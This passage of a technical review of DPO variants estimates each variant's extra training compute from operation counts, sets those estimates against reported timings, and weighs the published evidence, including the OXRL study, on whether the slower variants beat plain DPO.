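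With $q = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With $q = 0.73$, as for the wine pair, the loss is lowest when $\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)$ is about 1.0, so training doesn't favor widening the gap beyond that point. DP3O mixes this soft label with the original label in case the preference model is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. Their method is still slower than plain DPO because it also trains a preference model and uses it to label the pairs. This takes $16MT$ operations per pair for a preference model of $M$ parameters, which adds a fraction $M/N$ to the arithmetic of plain DPO on a policy of $N$ parameters. A preference model as large as the policy doubles the arithmetic, while one an eighth of the size adds 12.5%.

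But their explanation can't account for the whole gap. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same explicit source of rewards for offline and online DPO, and Sun and colleagues did the same for RPO, yet online training did better in both cases. Better labels may recover much of the gain when DPO starts with only a set of recorded choices, but they help less when a good reward model has already ranked the pairs.

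### A matched-budget comparison on images

None of these language experiments gives a direct method and reinforcement learning the same compute budget. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* comes closest, but it studies images. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images one token at a time, with DPO and GRPO on 5,600 prompts. To keep compute comparable, they used the same reward models and the same number of generated images per prompt for both methods. For DPO, they generated all the images before training and paired the best with the worst.

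| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, similar to the training prompts | 38.6 | 55.3 | 50.3 |
| GenEval, short prompts in a different style | 78.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 |

The DPO and GRPO scores are averages over the reward models tested, five on the first benchmark and four on the second. DPO scored 5 points higher on prompts like those used in training, even though its data became older as training went on. GRPO scored about 1 point higher on unfamiliar prompts. On those prompts, DPO fell below the starting model with two of the four reward models, while GRPO improved on it with all four. Running DPO in rounds raised its scores further on familiar prompts but eventually lowered them on unfamiliar ones. For this image model, then, a direct method that generated its own pairs did better on the task it trained for with a similar budget, while reinforcement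 learning generalized slightly better.

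## How much slower are refined versions of DPO, and why?

Refined versions of DPO range from no slower than the original to about three times as slow. Most of the difference comes from what a variant adds to the $16NT$ operations DPO needs for each pair. Some only rearrange numbers DPO already computes, while others run a large model several more times.

Most of the run times and ratios in this section are unconfirmed, as are the models and GPUs used. The figures are probably the developers' own timings of single runs. The operation count separately estimates how much compute each method should need, so a reported slowdown far from that estimate needs an explanation.

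### Reusing what DPO already computes

DPO can reduce its loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded-DPO (BDPO) to prevent this. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

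In the wine example, the reference model gave the colour lecture a log-probability of −35, and the policy later lowered it to −36. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture's log-probability is about −35.4, so the log-ratio is −0.38 instead of −1. This log-ratio cannot fall below −0.69, however unlikely the policy makes the lecture, so the policy eventually has to make the stain advice more likely to keep reducing the loss.

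The mixture takes one weighted sum per pair, and DPO already computes both probabilities. Judging by the number of operations, neither this method nor PLC-DPO should be measurably slower than DPO. Two older fixes for the same problem add equally little computation. DPO+NLL adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, and DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

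These methods can still take more compute to tune. When Cho and colleagues plotted the DPO+NLL loss for a simple case, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 on the SFT term did not fix DPO's problem, while a weight of 10 favoured moving far from the reference model. Only a weight of 1 gave the intended behaviour. BDPO also adds a setting to tune, $\lambda$.

### Adding a small network

DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response with equal weight. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives each token a weight, called its credit, which changes during training. A small network sets the credit from the size of the token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token at that point. A large log-ratio is less reliable where that uncertainty is high. The credits average 1 within each response, so the network can shift weight between tokens but cannot reduce the loss by shrinking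 every credit.

Both inputs come from forward passes that DPO already makes. In one unconfirmed timing, DPO took 97.1 minutes and Se-DPO took 103.7, or 6.8% longer. The network does far less arithmetic than a language model, so most of the extra 6.6 minutes would have to come from software overhead or noise. A single timing cannot separate the two, as the PLC-DPO measurements showed.

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GANPO, which adds two small networks. Like DPO, GANPO limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it compares the models' internal states as well as their token probabilities. It does this because sentences that share few words, such as "Hi there" and "Good morning to you", can still mean much the same.

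The two added networks are discriminators, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones. Each learns to distinguish the policy's final-layer states from the reference model's. The policy learns to make its states harder to distinguish while also learning from the usual preference loss.

GANPO needs the reference model's states, so its overhead depends heavily on the method it extends:

| Method extended | Operations before | Operations with GANPO, excluding discriminators | Predicted increase | Unconfirmed timing |
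|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $16NT$ | $16NT$ | 0% | 4–5% |
| SimPO | $12NT$ | $16NT$ | 33% | 34–50% |

DPO already runs the reference model, so its refined version adds only the discriminators, while SimPO's refined version also adds the reference pass. If the discriminators add 4% to 5% to DPO's training time, the predicted increase over SimPO is about 39%, which is within the reported range.

SimPO's measured run time suggests a smaller increase, of 25% for the reference pass or about 31% with the discriminators. The increase could be larger if the reference model takes up enough memory to force smaller batches. LoRA would also raise the percentage, because it reduces the computation for training the policy but not for the reference pass. SimPO with LoRA needs about $8NT$ operations per pair, so a reference pass of $4NT$ adds 50%.

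### Reading both responses together

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, let the policy see the competing response while it scores each answer. The log-ratios become

$$\rho_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

For the wine prompt, the policy scores the stain advice with the question and the colour lecture as input, then scores the colour lecture with the question and the stain advice as input. The idea is that people judge answers by comparing them, so the model should learn that way too. The finished model is given only the prompt, so InSPO adds no computation when the model is used.

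The additional context makes the policy's inputs longer. Prompt length matters here, unlike in the earlier counts, because a long prompt makes the added response a smaller part of the input. With prompts of $p$ tokens and responses of $T$ tokens, DPO takes $16N(p+T)$ operations per pair. InSPO adds $T$ tokens to each of the policy's two inputs, which takes another $12NT$:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{12NT}{16N(p+T)} = \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{T}{p+T}$$

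In unconfirmed measurements, InSPO added 18% to 25% to training time and 15% to 20% to memory use. The formula gives an overhead of 24% for HH-RLHF's median ratio of prompt to response length, but 53% for UltraFeedback's, where prompts are much shorter than responses. If the timings came from data like UltraFeedback, InSPO ran much faster than the formula predicts.

Padding could explain such a gap. If the software pads every input to the same maximum length, DPO spends time processing blank tokens, some of which InSPO replaces with useful text. Short texts that leave the GPU underused would have a similar effect. The memory overhead is easier to explain, because longer inputs need more memory for activations but the weights, gradients and optimizer averages stay the same size.

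### Scoring the data before training

B-DPO, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, changes how strongly DPO trains on each response in a pair. It estimates how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the response, a quantity called mutual information and written $I(x,y)$. The paper treats a high value as a sign that the model already understands the response well and may overfit to it. B-DPO multiplies the chosen response's log-ratio by

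$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I(x,y_l)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha + I(x,y_l)^\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. If the mutual information is 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, and $\alpha = 1$, the chosen response's weight is 0.5. The model then learns less from the response it already understands.

To estimate mutual information from stored responses, the model can process each response once with the prompt and once without it. These forward passes take $8NT$ operations per pair, half as many as one pass of DPO training. If the starting model does this before training, the forward passes with the prompt can also supply the reference log-probabilities that DPO needs. Then only the forward passes without the prompt are extra, and they add $4NT$ operations per pair, or 25%, to one pass of DPO training.

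In an unconfirmed timing, DPO took 1.5 hours and B-DPO took 1.9, about 27% longer. This is close to the estimate, but because the times are rounded, the true overhead could be anywhere from 19% to 34%. The estimate would also change if training made several passes over the data. Zhao and colleagues describe using text that the model generates itself to estimate its uncertainty when it has no prompt. If their software does this separately for each response, it is slower than reading stored text.

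### Computing the loss token by token

The KL penalty in TDPO (token-level DPO) compares the policy's and reference model's probabilities for every possible next token at each position, while DPO uses only their probabilities for the token that appears there.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenRatio* that TDPO and TIS-DPO still rely on a preference between whole responses and only distribute it over the tokens. Their method, TBPO, models a preference at each position between the next token of the chosen response and that of the rejected one, and stops at the end of the shorter response.

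Those two tokens usually follow different text. In the wine example, one might follow half a sentence about blotting and the other half a sentence about grape skins. TBPO has to correct for how promising each beginning already was, or it would give the next token credit for everything before it. The two versions make this correction differently:

- TBPO-Q adds a small network to the policy's last layer that predicts the correction. Its training does not change the rest of the policy.
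- TBPO-A estimates the correction from the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. Its estimator can use the probabilities of individual tokens instead of the full distribution.

The extra steps in TDPO and TBPO don't need another pass through a large model, so the operation count predicts almost no overhead. But according to unconfirmed ratios, TDPO takes 1.33 times as long to train as DPO, and TBPO takes 1.41 to 1.54 times as long. This is the largest relative gap between the predicted and reported training times.

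Moving large tables of probabilities through memory cannot explain much of the slowdown. Llama 3 8B, one of the two models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For a pair of 500-token responses, a full table of next-token probabilities takes up about 0.5 GB at 4 bytes per entry. An H100 can read it in 0.15 milliseconds, whereas DPO's arithmetic for the pair takes about 160 milliseconds at 40% of peak speed. Reading or writing 20 of these tables would add about 2% to DPO's time.

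Storing the tables could matter more, because keeping several per pair may require smaller batches. Software may also contribute, because standard DPO code has had years of tuning, while a new loss often starts as a research script. TBPO-A can avoid the full tables that TDPO needs, so if TBPO really is slower than TDPO, software is a more likely explanation than arithmetic.

### Adding a backward pass

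TI-DPO, from *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also weights tokens by importance, but it uses gradients to find the important ones. For each response, it takes the model's highest score for the final token and runs a backward pass from that score to the input. A token is important if a small change to its input representation would change the score a lot. TI-DPO mixes these importance values with a bell-shaped curve that gives more weight to the middle of the response, because the gradients are noisy and language models tend to make less use of text in the middle.

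Yang and colleagues say that TI-DPO takes about twice as long to train as DPO, mainly because of the additional backward pass, but they give no measured run time or hardware. They call this overhead "modest". Jiang and colleagues use the same word for GANPO's overhead, which is only about 4% if their timing is right.

One additional backward pass should not double the training time. A full backward pass over both responses takes $8NT$ operations, half of DPO's total. A pass that needs gradients only for the input takes about $4NT$, because it can skip the gradients for the weights. The total depends on how the software organises the work:

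| Work added to DPO | Additional operations | Total relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass for input gradients only, reusing DPO's forward pass | $4NT$ | 1.25 |
| Full backward pass, reusing DPO's forward pass | $8NT$ | 1.5 |
| Separate forward pass and full backward pass | $12NT$ | 1.75 |
| Separate forward and full backward passes, plus an anchor response | $22NT$ | 2.4 |

The last row includes operations that the paper's estimate leaves out. At each training step of TI-DPO, the policy also generates a third response, called the anchor. An additional loss term pulls the anchor towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Generating an anchor of $T$ tokens takes $2NT$ operations, training the policy on it takes $6NT$, and running the reference model on it takes $2NT$.

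TI-DPO would take about 3.5 times as long as DPO if the software generates the anchor one token at a time and generation takes ten times as long as training for the same amount of arithmetic. The paper's description also allows a faster method, in which the software samples each anchor token from probabilities that the policy has already computed. This would avoid generating the tokens one at a time.

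The claimed factor of 2 is therefore too high for the extra backward pass alone and too low for a version that generates anchors sequentially. A real run could still take twice as long without sequential generation, because GPUs that split a model's weights may have to exchange them again for each additional pass, and the memory for the additional gradients may force smaller batches. The factor may also be a rough estimate based on counting backward passes, since DPO makes one and TI-DPO makes two.

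### Training other models first

TIS-DPO estimates each token's importance by comparing two language models, one that favors good responses and one that favors bad ones. A token counts as important if the two models give it very different probabilities. In the wine example, "blot" might be much more likely under the first model, while "the" would be about equally likely under both.

TIS-DPO reportedly takes 3.04 times as long to train as DPO, though this figure is unconfirmed. If a developer trains each of the two contrasting models with DPO on the same pairs, the project needs three DPO runs instead of one, a factor of 3. Computing the weights also requires scoring both responses with both models, which takes $8NT$ operations if the models are as large as the policy and raises the predicted factor to 3.5. The reported ratio is closer to 3, so it may leave out the scoring, or the scoring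 may run faster than training for the same number of operations because forward passes need less memory and allow larger batches.

### Costs that a developer can pay once

A developer who trains many models on the same data can reuse some of this work. The table assumes ten runs from the same starting model, for example to compare learning rates, and treats all of B-DPO's and TIS-DPO's additional time as one-time preparation. Only TI-DPO's factor comes directly from a published statement. BDPO's comes from the operation count, and the others are unconfirmed.

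| Method | Time relative to DPO, one run | Average over ten runs | What recurs in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDPO | about 1 | about 1 | Almost nothing |
| GANPO, added to DPO | 1.04–1.05 | 1.04–1.05 | Running and training the discriminators |
| Se-DPO | 1.07 | 1.07 | Updating the credits |
| InSPO | 1.18–1.25 | 1.18–1.25 | Processing longer inputs |
| B-DPO | 1.27 | 1.03 | Almost nothing |
| TDPO | 1.33 | 1.33 | Comparing full distributions |
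| TBPO | 1.41–1.54 | 1.41–1.54 | Computing the token-level loss |
| TI-DPO | about 2 | about 2 | Measuring importance and producing anchors |
| TIS-DPO | 3.04 | 1.20 | Almost nothing |

TIS-DPO is the slowest method for a single run, but over ten runs it takes less time than TDPO, TBPO or TI-DPO. On these figures, its average time per run falls below TDPO's after seven runs. The same reasoning applies to TUR-DPO because it can reuse its stored graphs.

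The saving is smaller for a developer who changes the starting model. Mutual information varies between models, so the developer has to recalculate B-DPO's weights. The developer could reuse TIS-DPO's token weights if the new model divides text into the same tokens, but those weights would still reflect the two models that produced them.

Se-DPO's credits cannot be computed in advance, because they depend on the policy, which changes during training. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, only about a third of the tokens with the highest credits early in training were still in the top fifth at the end. TI-DPO also measures token importance with the current policy, so reusing its first set of token weights throughout training would make it a different method.

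Caching the reference model's outputs changes the comparison again. DPO needs two stored log-probabilities per pair. Se-DPO can store the reference log-probability and the uncertainty for each token, because neither changes during training. InSPO can use the same two log-probabilities as DPO, because its reference model doesn't take the competing response as input.

Caching the reference model's outputs takes much more storage for GANPO and TDPO than for DPO. If GANPO's discriminators use one internal state per token, caching those states for 60,000 pairs of 500-token responses would take about 490 GB for a model with a width of 4,096. For the same responses, caching the full next-token distributions that TDPO uses would take about 15 TB with Llama 3's vocabulary. Most developers would rerun the reference model during training instead.

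Over ten runs of one pass each, caching reduces DPO's average from $16NT$ to $12.4NT$ operations per pair. GANPO without caching would then take about 35% more time than DPO with caching, instead of 4% to 5% more, but only because DPO is faster.

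## Do the slower variants produce better models than plain DPO?

The published evidence is too weak to show whether they do. Developers of slower variants report higher scores than plain DPO, sometimes by a wide margin, but they usually choose and set up the baseline themselves. A broad independent comparison found that none of the variants it tested was significantly better than DPO, but it left out the slower ones and could easily have missed a gain of several points.

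### Reported gains and their costs

Many of these papers use AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. GANPO's training times remain unconfirmed.

| Refinement | Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain | Change in answer length | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
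| GANPO, added to DPO | Gemma-2 2B | 27.8% | 29.7% | 1.9 | −0.2% | 4–5% |
| GANPO, added to DPO | Llama-3 8B | 32.3% | 33.9% | 1.5 | +0.1% | 4–5% |
| GANPO, added to SimPO | Gemma-2 2B | 36.0% | 36.7% | 0.7 | +0.3% | 34–50% |
| GANPO, added to SimPO | Llama-3 8B | 48.3% | 50.5% | 2.2 | −0.1% | 34–50% |
| Se-DPO | Llama-3 8B | 38.2% | 47.4% | 9.2 | +21% | 7%, timed on a 3B model |

GANPO's gains are small enough to be partly luck. With 805 prompts, the sampling error of a single win rate is about 1.7 points. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, and all four comparisons favor GANPO, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But when Jiang and colleagues tried simpler discriminators on the Gemma model, those scored 27.0% and 27.5%, slightly below plain DPO. They compared the designs on the same benchmark they used for the headline result, which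 tends to inflate the winner's score.

GANPO may help more when the model samples more randomly. When decoding changed from greedy, which always picks the most likely token, to sampling at a temperature of 1.0, the DPO model's accuracy at following formatting instructions fell by nearly 20%, while the GANPO model's fell by less.

Se-DPO's gain is too large to blame on sampling error, and 7% more training time is too little to explain it. Other results in the paper are less favourable:

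- Zhao and colleagues measured the overhead on a 3B model, where the unadjusted gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.6 points, about half the 9.8 points on the 8B model.
- The 8B model's score on MT-Bench fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9 with Se-DPO. A version trained on labels from a different preference model scored above 9 for writing but only 3.9 for maths.
- Se-DPO starts with a short period of ordinary DPO, called the warmup. On Arena-Hard, the 3B model scored 28.8% with a warmup of 4% of training, 22.1% with none, 22.8% with 20% and 25.2% with 50%. Plain DPO scored 23.2%, so two of the four settings lost to it.
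- The DPO baseline used hyperparameters from an earlier paper on another variant. Nothing in the paper suggests that DPO received a similar search.

Li and colleagues support InSPO with experiments and a proof that the best policy given both the prompt and a competing answer does at least as well as the best policy given only the prompt. The two are equally good if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences correctly. However, the finished InSPO model is never given a competing answer, so the proof does not guarantee that it beats DPO in use.

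### Why answer length matters

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. An answer to the wine prompt that lists six remedies may beat one that gives only the best remedy, even if the user needs just one. A training method can therefore raise its win rate by making the model wordier.

Length control fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length between the two answers as one input. The model is then used to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Se-DPO's answers were 21% longer than DPO's, but the adjustment reduces its lead only from 9.8 points to 9.2, so length explains little of the gain. Length control does not correct for other features that might sway a judge, such as headings and bullet points.

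Controlling for length can also reverse a ranking. In the same experiment, SimPO trailed DPO by 3.8 points before the adjustment and led by 3.0 points after it. The two models' answers had almost the same average length, so the reversal presumably comes from how length varied between prompts.

### One variant, opposite verdicts

SimPO is faster than DPO, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a slower method is worth the extra time. It is useful here because three research groups that did not develop SimPO have compared it with DPO.

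| Test | Model | SimPO's score minus DPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama-3 8B | +16.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Llama-3 8B | +10.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama-3 8B | +3.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Llama-3 8B | −3.8 |
| OXRL study, GSM8K, strict marking | Qwen2.5 7B | +2.0 |
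| OXRL study, GSM8K, flexible marking | Qwen2.5 7B | −4.0 |
| OXRL study, GSM8K, strict marking | Qwen2.5 1.5B | −10.4 |

The first four rows use the same starting model and prompts from the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Zhao and colleagues had the starting model write new responses for the pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

Plain DPO's scores also vary widely between the two papers. On Gemma-2 2B, its unadjusted win rate was 22.8% for Jiang and colleagues and 40.8% for Zhao and colleagues. That 18-point difference is about twice the biggest gain in the first table. Zhao and colleagues' Gemma model already scored 32.8% before any preference training, so the two teams' evaluation setups probably also differ. A variant's score in one paper is therefore not comparable with DPO's score in another.

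### The OXRL study

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove such differences by running every method in one framework, OXRL. (This is not the InSPO paper.) The framework keeps the model, data, optimizer and evaluation fixed and changes only the training algorithm and any extra models or rollouts it needs. The study included about 240 training runs and took about 235 H100 GPU-hours.

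All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family and were trained on GSM8K. The preference methods used pairs of the models' own answers to the training problems. The main comparison covers eight algorithms at four model sizes, although not every algorithm ran at every size. The table leaves out two other versions of reinforcement learning. SGRPO is a form of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible marking |
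|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the preference methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. Li concludes that rankings on small models do not predict rankings on large ones. The 7B runs used LoRA while the smaller ones updated all the weights, but LoRA made little difference at 3B, so it probably did not cause the change in ranking.

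The marking rule is a better explanation for SimPO's lead. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible marking also accepts a correct number written another way. SimPO ranks first of the five trained 7B models under strict marking but fourth under flexible marking. Its lead over DPO under strict marking is only 2 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 1 point. Format matters even more at 3B, where the starting model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% under flexible marking. SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible one to about 44% and 43%, respectively.

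A separate experiment compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B, with five runs of each. Eleven variants averaged higher than DPO and eight averaged lower. The table shows the two highest, the two lowest and three from the middle.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
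| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. With 19 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one would appear significant by chance. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, and compares the result to a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks in which most refinements did not significantly beat the original.

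The study also compares the training time of DPO and online reinforcement learning. SGRPO used two GPUs and DPO used one, so the ratio of SGRPO's training time to DPO's is twice as large in GPU-hours as in wall-clock time.

| Model size | DPO | SGRPO | Wall-clock ratio | GPU-hour ratio | SGRPO's accuracy minus DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 4 min | 183 min | 46 | 92 | −1.5 |
| 1.5B | 20 min | 84 min | 4.2 | 8.4 | +8.9 |

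SGRPO took less than half as long on the larger model, and the paper does not explain why. The 46-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to other runs. The extra compute did not guarantee a better model. At 1.5B parameters, another version of GRPO scored 39.6%, and a third version broke down and scored 5.2%.

### Could the study have detected a gain?

Probably not, unless the gain was very large. Taking DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points for both methods, the standard error of a difference between two five-run averages is

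$$2.27 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.44 \text{ points}$$

With so few runs, a variant's measured lead has to be about 4.3 standard errors, or about 6 points, to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points fell short, although an ordinary 95% confidence interval puts its true lead between roughly 1 and 7 points.

According to the paper, five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. With the spread it reports, the chance is closer to 1%, and the true gain would have to be about 8 points to be detected 80% of the time. The result rules out very large gains from these variants on this task, but not gains of 2 or 3 points, which many developers would want.

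The reported spread is doubtful. Training runs differ partly because a random seed sets the order of the examples. Li found that the software ignored the chosen seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs were often copies of one another. In the 20-method experiment, 12 methods had exactly the same final loss in all five runs. Identical models should give identical answers under greedy decoding, yet the results table shows a spread for every method. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the $p$-values may be wrong in either direction.

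After fixing the problem, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters, three times each. IPO beat DPO with all three seeds, by an average of 3.2 points, although the paper estimates that changing the loss has an effect of only about 1 point. Three runs per method are too few to settle the matter, and at 7B, DPO scored higher than IPO.

Default settings are another weakness, since a variant may need different values from DPO. The study used $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. In the paper's version of the loss, these values make SimPO aim for a gap of

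$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5$$

between the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected one's. A model is unlikely to get near that target, so SimPO's poor results at small sizes may come from the settings and not the method.

The two highest-ranked variants, ORPO and DPOP, both discourage the model from making the chosen response less likely, ORPO through its SFT term and DPOP through its penalty. SFT alone scored 54.4% in the repaired runs, about the same as ORPO. On school maths, much of the benefit may therefore come from making good solutions more likely rather than from a better preference loss.

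The 20 methods in the study did not include Se-DPO, GANPO, InSPO, B-DPO, TDPO, TBPO, TI-DPO or TIS-DPO. The study mainly tested changes to the loss that add little compute. Its results are a reason to be sceptical of new variants in general, but they are not direct evidence about slower methods that run a large model several more times.

A study that varies the settings as well as the seeds needs many more runs. According to Li, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher and colleagues, 2025) used 3,500 runs for 17 algorithms, or about 200 each, at a single model size.

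### Giving DPO the same budget

A variant that takes twice as long as DPO should beat the best model that DPO can produce in that time. The main comparisons for Se-DPO and GANPO do not give DPO any extra tuning, data or epochs. The extra time hardly matters for Se-DPO, which takes only 7% longer than DPO. With a dataset of 60,000 pairs, that would let DPO train on only about 4,000 more. Tuning both methods equally matters far more in that comparison. For a method that doubles or triples the training time, giving DPO the same time could change the result.

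If a developer tunes DPO by stopping each combination of learning rate and $\beta$ after 30% of a run and finishing only the best, twice DPO's normal budget is enough to try four combinations, and three times is enough for seven. The variant should get the same total budget to tune its own settings, including any that DPO does not have.

**Repeated runs.** Running DPO twice with identical settings helps, because the developer can keep the better model. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two runs beats the mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average. That is 1.3 points with the standard deviation of 2.27 points in the 20-method experiment, and about 0.4 points with the much smaller one in DPO's repaired runs. The developer has to choose between the models on separate validation problems, because choosing on the test set would inflate the score.

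**Data and epochs.** A DPO run could also use more pairs or make more passes over the same ones. More passes can make a model worse, so the control should be the best of several DPO runs with different numbers of pairs and passes.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* gives an example of such a comparison, although it studies reinforcement learning for models that read images and text. Its method, ZPPO, does extra work on questions the model usually gets wrong by adding earlier answers to the prompt, some from a larger teacher model, and having the model try again. The researchers compared ZPPO with GRPO, including GRPO runs with twice the rollouts, twice the epochs, or both. Every GRPO run in the table also revisits hard questions.

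| Method | 0.8B, text | 0.8B, images | 2B, text | 2B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 59.2 |
| GRPO, twice the rollouts | 29.0 | 46.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| GRPO, twice the epochs | 28.6 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 59.4 |
| GRPO, twice both | 28.9 | 45.7 | 47.4 | 59.6 |
| ZPPO | 33.1 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

The scores are averages over 10 mostly text-only benchmarks and 16 image benchmarks. Doubling rollouts or epochs made the GRPO runs take longer than ZPPO's but improved their scores by at most half a point. ZPPO improved scores by about 3 to 5 points, so longer training alone cannot explain the gain.

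ZPPO also had help from a 27B teacher, which the GRPO runs lacked. To test how much the form of that help mattered, the researchers gave GRPO hints written by the teacher. The 0.8B model averaged 47.2 on images with these hints, and 48.6 when the prompt instead contained one correct and one incorrect answer, which is the main component of ZPPO at that size.

If a DPO variant uses a stronger model to score tokens or check claims, the plain DPO baseline should use that model too, for instance to relabel its preference pairs. Otherwise, we can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the new loss and how much comes from the stronger model.

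## When is a modest slowdown worth paying for?

Developers of DPO variants that train more slowly than plain DPO rarely deny the extra time, but they argue that it is worthwhile. Their reasons hold only in some situations.

### "Training happens only once"

TI-DPO doubles training time, but Yang and colleagues call the increase fixed and modest because it ends when training ends and the finished model answers questions as quickly as before. Li and colleagues make the same case for InSPO, which added 22% to training time on Llama-3-8B but did not slow the finished model. This argument is serious because a model may answer millions of questions after a training run of a few hours. Some other ways to improve answers, such as switching to a larger model or generating several answers and keeping the best, make every answer more expensive.

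But developers usually train a model more than once. Li and colleagues list 28 combinations of settings to search across the five methods they extended. If developers searched all of them with InSPO on Llama-3-8B, the 22% overhead would add up to about six ordinary runs. They would incur this overhead again after changing the base model or collecting new preference data.

Inference takes the same compute per token, but longer answers take longer to generate, and Se-DPO's answers were 21% longer than DPO's. InSPO may also lengthen answers. On Llama-3-8B, it raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.2 points, but the length-adjusted win rate did not change, as would be expected if the answers had grown longer.

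### "It is still far cheaper than RLHF"

TI-DPO best supports this argument, because Yang and colleagues compared it with both DPO and GRPO. The average scores across six benchmarks and three base models were 57.7 for DPO, 62.1 for GRPO and 62.3 for TI-DPO. If reinforcement learning takes 3 to 20 times as much compute as DPO, a method that matches GRPO with twice DPO's compute uses between a third and nine-tenths less compute than reinforcement learning.

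Averaging the paper's separate results for the three base models gives TI-DPO 61.9, which puts it just behind GRPO rather than tied with it. The paper shows a tie because three of TI-DPO's six combined scores are higher than the separate results support. TI-DPO did worse than GRPO on mathematics and knowledge questions, but better on coding, truthfulness and following instructions.

TI-DPO lowers the training bill only for developers who would otherwise run reinforcement learning, and it would double the bill for those who already use DPO. The TI-DPO paper's abstract obscures this difference by describing the method as computationally efficient compared with both DPO and RLHF.

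### "Alignment is a small share of the total"

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO took 60, or 1.6% of pretraining. Making PPO 20% slower would have added compute equal to about 0.3% of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. For the 32B Think version of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues count 95,900 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 740,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Reinforcement learning then comes to about 13% of pretraining. Part of the rise from 1.6% comes from measuring GPU-hours instead of operations, because GPU-hours include the time lost to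 slow generation. Olmo 3 is also only one model, and its developers chose to train it on very long chains of reasoning.

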